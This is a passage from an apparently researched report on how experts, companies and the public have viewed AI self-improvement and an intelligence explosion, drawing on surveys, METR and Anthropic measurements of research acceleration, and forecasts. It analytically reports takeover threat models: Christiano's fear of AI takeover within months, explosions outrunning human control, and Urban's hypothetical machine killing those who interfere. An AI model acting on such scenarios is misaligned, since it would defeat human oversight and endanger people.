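| Most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 60% | 21% | 8% |

Two-thirds of the replies came from the conference groups, whose members had attended events that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The other two groups put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in five. The people at the general intelligence conferences were committed to building human-level AI, and most of them did technical work, yet they gave catastrophe the highest chance of any group. It would be hard to call them either optimists or pessimists. They expected human-level AI to have a larger effect than the other technical researchers expected, so they took the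 worst case more seriously.

Some people refused on principle to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI since the 1960s, told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They worried that other sceptics had stayed away for the same reason, so they pressed 28 people who hadn't replied. Only three then responded. Those three didn't expect high-level machine intelligence to arrive especially late, but they are too few to support a conclusion.

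### The same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023

In three surveys, AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions of people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, which makes the surveys the best available test of whether researchers changed their minds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) the second, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) the third.

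The survey researchers presented the intelligence explosion as an argument that "some people" had made. According to the argument, if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI would speed up technology, including AI itself. In less than five years, this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Respondents were asked, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" The detailed answers for 2023 come from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a copy of the results on the forum LessWrong.

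| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Explosion argument likely or quite likely correct | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| About an even chance | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely or quite unlikely | 49% | 46% | 47% |
| Extremely good outcome (median) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad outcome (median) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Even chance of machines better at every task by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
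| Society should give safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so between 232 and 386 people judged the explosion argument in each round. Their answers hardly changed in seven years, nor did the median chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome (the example was human extinction). The average chance fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in the third round, in October 2023, even though warnings had become much louder that year. The round came months after a widely publicised statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

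The expected date moved thirteen years earlier between the second round and the third, while opinions about the outcome stayed roughly the same. This fits what the replies to Kurzweil suggested, that when people expect the machines has little to do with whether they welcome them. The share of researchers who wanted society to give more priority to safety research also rose by about twenty percentage points, even though they had become no more likely to predict disaster. Nearly all of that rise came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

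Respondents who wanted more safety research did not necessarily want AI progress to stop. In 2023, 35 per cent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38 per cent said faster progress would, and 27 per cent preferred the current speed.

Müller and Bostrom's 18 per cent for catastrophe in 2013 is an average, while the 5 per cent from AI Impacts in 2016 is a median, so comparing them could wrongly suggest that fear had collapsed. A minority of respondents give very high numbers, which raise the average but have little effect on the median. It is fairer to compare averages for published researchers, which were 8 per cent for the most cited authors in 2013, 14 per cent in 2022 and 9 per cent in 2023. Even this comparison is rough, because only 29 of the most cited authors replied and the surveys asked about different machines. The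 later surveys asked about one that beats people at every task, which is harder to build than one that can do most jobs as well as a typical person.

### Hope and fear in the same answer

In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 58 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A newspaper could accurately have used either figure as its headline, but many respondents belong to both groups. Of those who leaned towards good outcomes, 48 per cent gave extremely bad ones at least a 5 per cent chance. Of those who leaned towards bad outcomes, 59 per cent gave extremely good ones at least a 5 per cent chance. Among all respondents, 64 per cent put some probability on both extremes.

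Someone who gives a 30 per cent chance to rapid human flourishing and a 10 per cent chance to extinction can write a hopeful essay one year and an alarming one the next without changing either estimate. Famous authors may also have changed which possibility they wrote about without changing their estimates. Unlike such essays, a survey that makes people divide 100 per cent between outcomes shows how likely they think each one is.

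### What a change of wording can do

The probabilities are not very reliable. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and another group when they would be able to do every *occupation*. The forecasts for an even chance were 2047 and 2116, nearly seventy years apart for almost the same event. The form of the question also affected the answers. People asked to name a year for a given probability put an even chance 17 years away, while people asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

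The questions about extinction have a similar problem. In both 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked some people how likely AI advances were to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and asked others how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median answer was 5 per cent to the first question and 10 per cent to the second. Chance could explain the gap in 2022, when each question had only about 150 answers, but it is a poor explanation for 2023, when they had 1,321 and 661. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

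Grace and colleagues mention an even more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether they first saw examples of unlikely events. A change of a few points between surveys with different wording therefore means very little. A stable answer to an unchanged question is better evidence, even if the number is unreliable, because a bias in the wording should affect every round about equally.

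Self-selection is harder to deal with. In 2023 AI Impacts offered $50 and kept its invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, but about five in six of the people it contacted didn't answer. In 2016 Grace and colleagues compared 406 respondents with 399 people who hadn't replied. The two groups came from much the same regions, but those who hadn't replied had been in the field for an average of 11 years, compared with 9 for respondents, and had considerably more citations. Nobody knows whether they were also less worried about AI. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, though respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else.

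### Researchers since 2025

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them academics or current or former staff of the leading AI companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. The most common worry, raised in 18 interviews, was that automated research would make every other danger arrive sooner. The next, raised in 17, was that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind.

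The interviews by Field and colleagues are better evidence of how people reason than of how many agree, so setting their 20 out of 25 beside the AI Impacts figures doesn't show that alarm has risen sharply. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", and others through a training programme for AI safety researchers. Of the 182 people they invited, 157 didn't take part.

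Most of the company researchers thought that steady improvements would be enough to automate AI research, while the academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Researchers at the companies said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised it in academic circles risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers attributed the gap to having watched progress from the inside. Others pointed out that believers tend to go to work for the companies, which also have investors to impress. These explanations could all be true, and they complicate any history based on published papers. If the subject was bad for an academic career in 2025, it presumably was in 1995 too, so the shortage of academic warnings from that time may have as much to do with reputation as with belief.

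The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) draws on a standing panel of specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, both groups came to expect a larger impact from AI. This change doesn't show whether they expect the impact to be good or bad, which Good called the sign. Assuming AI will outdo nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

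### What the public worries about

Most people's main hopes and fears about AI have little to do with an intelligence explosion. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, found that 48 per cent put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes. The most common fear was losing jobs to AI, at 64 per cent, followed by people becoming dependent on AI for their thinking, at 56 per cent. All three could happen without AI ever designing a better AI.

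Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. In June 2026, 52 per cent said more concerned, 9 per cent more excited, and 37 per cent equally both. A year earlier the figures were 50, 10 and 38 per cent, so public opinion barely moved during a year of very fast progress. The big change came earlier, when the share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52 per cent in August 2023. This is the clearest swing towards worry in any of these surveys, and it happened while AI researchers' expectations of disaster stayed level or fell.

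### Thirty years of one newspaper

Old newspapers can fill in some of the years without surveys. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied everything the New York Times had published since January 1986, more than three million articles. They worked as follows:

1. They picked out the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in all.
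2. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, judged how relevant it was to AI, and rated its attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic.
3. The workers also marked any specific hopes and concerns, such as better healthcare or loss of control. A mark from one worker was enough.
4. Fast and Horvitz discarded the irrelevant paragraphs and counted the articles year by year.

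Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Coverage of AI reached its lowest point in 1995 and began to climb steeply in late 2009. In those later years, the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control rose to more than three times its 1980s level. Hopes for healthcare also rose, as did favourable mentions of people merging with machines, the future Kurzweil had promised. The newspaper printed more hopes and more fears, with no sign of fear replacing hope.

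The counts for particular fears are small. Loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years. When Fast and Horvitz checked the one-mark rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out didn't express that concern. Part of the rise also reflects a newspaper reporting warnings from prominent people. A 2009 report described computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of control, and a 2015 article named Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking as worried. Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in comments on the website Reddit between 2010 and 2015, but Reddit users also read the news, so their comments are not independent of press coverage.

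There is very little press coverage of AI to count from the founders' time. Only short summaries of the articles are available for 1956 to 1986, and just 40 of those mention AI, the first in 1977.

The study ends before chatbots became popular. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines 5,846 articles from the twelve months around ChatGPT's launch. In the six months after the launch, coverage grew about tenfold, relied more on experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely with danger. Concern among the American public also jumped during this period, but the timing alone can't show whether people were reacting to the articles or to the chatbots themselves.

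### An experiment with headlines

Experiments can separate the effect of news from other influences because they randomly assign what people read. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three, with 10,800 participants in total, for *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They tested a common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about its immediate effects on society, and others about its benefits.

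The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which worried every group much more. The result makes it more plausible that news coverage in 2023 raised public concern, at least for a while, though reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from reading the news for a year.

This finding doesn't fully answer the complaint that extinction stories crowd out other problems. Readers can worry about extinction without caring any less about biased software, but parliaments have limited time for debate and foundations have limited money. Extinction stories could still take some of that time and money away from other problems.

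## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed could only say how plausible they found the argument for an intelligence explosion. That argument starts from a machine that is good at designing machines, but until about 2024 AI contributed too little to AI research for anyone to measure whether it made the research faster. Several groups tried to measure this over the next two years. By the end of 2026, people who promised faster science and people who wanted to stop AI development were citing the same measurements.

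### Sixteen programmers and a coin toss

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, ran the best-known early experiment in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer on the tasks where they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20 per cent.

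METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) suggests one reason. Code written by AI agents often passed automated tests but very rarely passed human review, and a programmer can lose a lot of time fixing code that nearly works.

The result was soon out of date. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that newer models needed much less guidance and that still citing the figure three months later would be a mistake. The same programmer had kept important or daunting tasks out of the study for fear of having to do them without AI.

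The choice of tasks became a serious problem when METR (2026) ran a follow-up. Programmers probably held back the tasks on which AI helped them most, so the new estimate of the speedup was likely too low. One programmer compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. By February 2026 METR thought that newer tools did speed programmers up, but it no longer trusted this kind of trial to measure the speedup.

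The slowdown is now in the past, but the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of how fast they work.

### Eight times as much code

AI companies can also measure their staff's output. *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for Anthropic's research institute in mid-2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

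Faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of a researcher's job, just as faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for experiments. If coding takes up half of a researcher's week, making it eight times faster makes the researcher less than 1.8 times as fast, and even instantaneous coding would only double the pace. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic had already encountered it, because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

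Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the same arithmetic to argue for a large speed-up. He reasoned that if code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers would have had no reason to produce more than about twice as much code as before. They produced eight times as much, so extra code must be able to replace some of the other work, for instance by letting people test an idea instead of debating it. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. That is a big assumption, and others at METR disagreed with him. One commenter on Kwa's note said that easier coding had let them test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

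Anthropic also surveyed its research teams in March 2026, and the median answer among 130 people was that they produced about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's work on how people overestimate such gains. METR (2026) had judged that a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk. That survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

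Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up work can overstate the value it adds. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. An example from Anthropic shows why the two differ. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic would presumably never have paid someone to do it for that long, so the company saved much less than four years of work.

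Timed tasks avoid the problem of self-judgement. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. The average speed-up was about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In another test, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent, using $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

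### OpenAI's research interns

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

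Most of its figures measure how much people use the agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. They had overtaken human labour only in June. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the workday figure as one that finds something in that time.

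Other figures measure something closer to results. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though researchers also had much more computing power. Agents succeeded at harder tasks than before, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures because the work that is hardest to automate takes up a growing share of people's time.

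### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure how fast the models themselves are improving, which none of these figures shows. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. From August to October, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, without payment from the company. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

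The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's figure may be higher because its earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

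METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to avoid helping its competitors. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement as an outside group that saw the data, which is better evidence than a company's word but much weaker than published results.

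The speedup figure matters partly because Anthropic had tied a safety threshold to it. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic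 had specified a point at which to start worrying, which nobody could have done in Good's time, and by November people were arguing over whether the speedup was 1.97 or 2.

### Researchers, algorithms and computing power

Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, argued that AI must be speeding up the researchers far more than twofold. Suppose half of the growth in capability comes from better algorithms and half from larger training runs:

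1. If the runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total.
2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement again.

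Cotra considered a range of assumptions and estimated a speedup of roughly tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passed outside the company. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. The two figures are close, but self-reports can be wrong, as in METR's 2025 trial, where programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause of the acceleration, but that may not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. Tadepalli's model makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling the pace of progress then takes about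 7.4 times as much labour if computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, but only about 4.2 times as much if it doubles relative to that trend. Tadepalli estimated that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. That share depends partly on how the extra computing power is credited, though, since in this account the company bought it because AI had made it more useful.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had dominated the growth in capability in recent years. He also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders' estimates had usually been too high. If algorithms matter this much, automating the work of inventing them could speed up progress a great deal, and anyone who tracks only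 the size of training runs will miss much of that progress. Doubling the total rate of growth may also take less than Cotra's tenfold increase in labour. If algorithms supply three-quarters of the growth instead of half, they need to improve only 2.3 times as fast to double the total, which by the same square rule takes about 5.4 times the labour.

But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible, because a company may train a fairly small final model after spending heavily on the experiments that showed how to build it. A limit on computing power could therefore still slow the loop, though a limit that covers only some models might not. When OpenAI restricted work on its newest model in August, use of chips for that class of model fell by 59 per cent in a week, but work on other models took up about 85 per cent of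 the freed capacity.

### How a forecast moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the well-known scenario "AI 2027", had been adjusting its forecast dates all year. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead hardly changed their dates but adopted a new method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

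Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo expected this soonest, and even he gave only an even chance of it happening before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

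Their reasoning began with METR's two figures. Four-fifths of a doubling comes to a speed-up of between 1.7 and 1.8, depending on whether one splits the growth by multiplying or by adding, and they used 1.7. Their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to so large an effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They then tried several ways of projecting forward:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
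|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much research work it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. The methods roughly agree, but this is less reassuring because most of them use data from one company and several depend on the same METR estimate. If the true figure is at the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution is only about 1.2. That would hardly have been surprising, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Lifland and colleagues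 published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and said they had no strong conclusions about why their earlier model was wrong. Their forecast is a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but it depends heavily on an estimate that METR called very uncertain.

### Verifiable and open-ended work

On the same day, 10 November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They accept that AI is transformative, will keep improving quickly and may automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They argue that changes in people and organisations, more than changes in capability, will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

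The measurements support the second point fairly well. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up comes from a test scored on speed. The evidence on judgement is more mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked its models what they would have done next. A copy of Claude judged the answers. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

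Favaro and Clark reply that most progress in AI comes from trying something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. They also suspect that AI will eventually acquire research judgement, as it has acquired other abilities it once lacked. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent fits that view, though it covers only five months.

The AI Futures Project was forecasting what AI companies will be able to build, while Kapoor and his colleagues were mostly asking how soon AI will change everyone else's lives. The point about organisations concerns the second question. A hospital may take years to change how it works, whatever happens in a laboratory, and Favaro and Clark agree that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". Both views could be right for a few years. The two groups disagree more directly about what to do. Kapoor and his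 colleagues recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which takes time that the forecasters think people may not have.

### The same figures, for and against

The vocabulary changed along with the evidence. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" suddenly became common on social media after Anthropic's page appeared, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. When OpenAI published its figures in September, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the company hadn't spelled out the abbreviation RSI. Willison (2026) suspected it was "their new AGI", the new name for what the company was working towards. But OpenAI's target date of March 2028 is for an AI researcher that works under human supervision. The company set no date for full recursive self-improvement, and wrote that its reasons for automating research did not make rapid self-improvement "necessarily an outcome we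 should pursue".

Anthropic and OpenAI saw both promise and danger in AI that improves itself. Anthropic wrote that AI able to build itself "could bring enormous good for the world in science, healthcare, and beyond", but also that an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing". OpenAI hoped that "automated research could help us solve alignment", the problem of making AI follow human intentions and values, but admitted that it did not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Fortune (2026) reported that some outsiders expected automated research to produce a breakthrough in safety, while many safety experts feared an "intelligence explosion" that would outrun human control.

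METR's figure got a similar reception. Scripps News reported the finding under the headline *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development. In Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls for a pause because he thinks AI systems might take over within six to twelve months.

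A twofold speed-up can support either side because, like Kurzweil's curves, it measures only a rate. None of these measurements settles whether safety research is speeding up as much as the rest of AI research, which would help to decide between the two sides. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

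### What a loop without people would look like

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says it has not achieved this. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers reported "signs of life" to METR. More code, faster progress and agents that work for longer do not show that AI can complete the whole process alone, because people could still be making the few decisions on which everything else depends.

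A convincing demonstration would require an AI system to do AI research without human help. A company could give the system a fixed amount of computing power and let it choose the research, run the experiments, train a successor and check the result. The successor would have to be better at AI research, including work without a ready-made score, and then repeat the whole process, because a single round could be a lucky find or use up the last easy improvements. The computing power would have to stay the same between rounds, since an increase might explain the gains. Outside evaluators would also need to see the records, though Anthropic's redactions suggest a company would be reluctant to publish them.

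Even that would not prove that an explosion had begun. If r, the return on research effort, is below 1, a fully automated loop will still slow down with every round. A large acceleration could also be dangerous before full automation, a risk that METR criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking. A company whose researchers work ten times as fast could change the world very quickly even if people still choose the experiments.

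## Statements by companies, campaigners and governments, 2014 to 2026

The companies that supply these measurements, and their critics, also publish essays, pledges and letters about where AI is heading. These texts are good evidence of what their signatories were willing to promise or ask for in front of a particular audience, but not of what they privately believe, since people who run companies, campaigns and governments often gain something by sounding hopeful or alarmed. A reader can still usually tell what outcome the signatories say they expect, what they say will decide it, and what they want done.

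### Bostrom's readers

Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a dense work of philosophy, in July 2014, and it became a bestseller. He thought disaster was likely if people built a superintelligence before learning how to control it. He wanted researchers to solve the control problem first, not to give up on the idea. He recommended "a bitter determination to be as competent as we can", which he compared to preparing for a hard exam.

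Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI developers were "summoning the demon", and that some regulatory oversight might be wise.

The physicist Stephen Hawking first warned about AI in May 2014, two months before the publication of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, though he is often listed among those the book alarmed. He and three other scientists wrote in the *Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They credited the argument to Good and Vinge. Hawking's better-known warning, which he gave to the BBC that December, left out the condition and said that full AI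 "could spell the end of the human race".

Tim Urban explained the idea to a much larger audience in January 2015, in two long essays on his blog *Wait But Why*, the first based mostly on Kurzweil's curves and the second largely on Bostrom. Urban pictured every species on a balance beam, with extinction on one side and immortality on the other, and expected superintelligence to knock humanity permanently to one side or the other. In his main example, a start-up tells a machine called Turry to produce as many handwritten notes as it can, and Turry kills everyone who might interfere.

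The AI researcher Andrew Ng dismissed such warnings, comparing worry about evil machines to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Others accepted much of the danger but continued their research. In a conversation reported in the New Yorker's November 2015 profile of Bostrom, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made modern AI possible, said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Nobody could have guessed this from his work. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

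### The warning becomes a reason to build

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had also read Bostrom. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post, in March, he asked all governments to regulate it, ideally in a way that would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". He proposed that, beyond a certain point, developers should have to work on computers cut off from the internet and get human approval for every new version of self-improving software.

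On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote in a private email to Elon Musk, later released in court documents from a lawsuit, that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before.

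Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit, with pledges of a billion dollars. They wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society". Altman's view of the stakes had hardly changed since February, but he now thought the outcome would depend mainly on who built such AI first, and he went from asking for regulation to building it himself. Cadets at West Point had made the same argument to Chalmers, with a foreign power as the rival instead of Google.

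Musk and Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that the best protection was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no person or company could monopolize it. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that whether this works depends on the speed of takeoff. He argued that many well-meaning users can restrain a few bad ones if progress is slow, but that if it is fast, publishing the research gives the most careless group an equal chance of being first. OpenAI later stopped publishing the details of its best models, citing both safety and competition.

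The argument could also justify more than one company, since each founder could point to the others as a reason to keep going. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, hoping to build AI more carefully than others would. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, set up xAI in March 2023.

### Twenty-two words about extinction

Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in the same month that he set up xAI. The Institute asked every laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories paused.

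In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a shorter statement, a single sentence of 22 words. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed it. None of them had signed the call for a pause.

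The sentence answers only the first of the three questions, and only by naming a risk. It contains nothing about how AI would cause extinction, so someone who feared engineered viruses and had never heard of an intelligence explosion could agree with it. A "priority" might mean more research, a licensing system or a ban. This vagueness let people with opposite plans sign it. The statement is strong evidence that heads of AI companies could now talk openly about extinction, but it is no evidence that they agreed on what to do.

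In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. The figure made the pledge easier to check than a general promise. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024.

### Promises and warnings about the same machine

Five well-known texts from the next two years describe roughly the same technology, AI that outdoes people at nearly everything and might arrive within a few years:

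| Text | Outcome | What decides it | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) | Enormous benefits if people manage the risks | The choices of builders and democracies | Build carefully and share the benefits |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, "AI 2027" (April 2025) | Extinction in one ending, survival in the other | Whether the leading company slows down in time | Debate the scenario |
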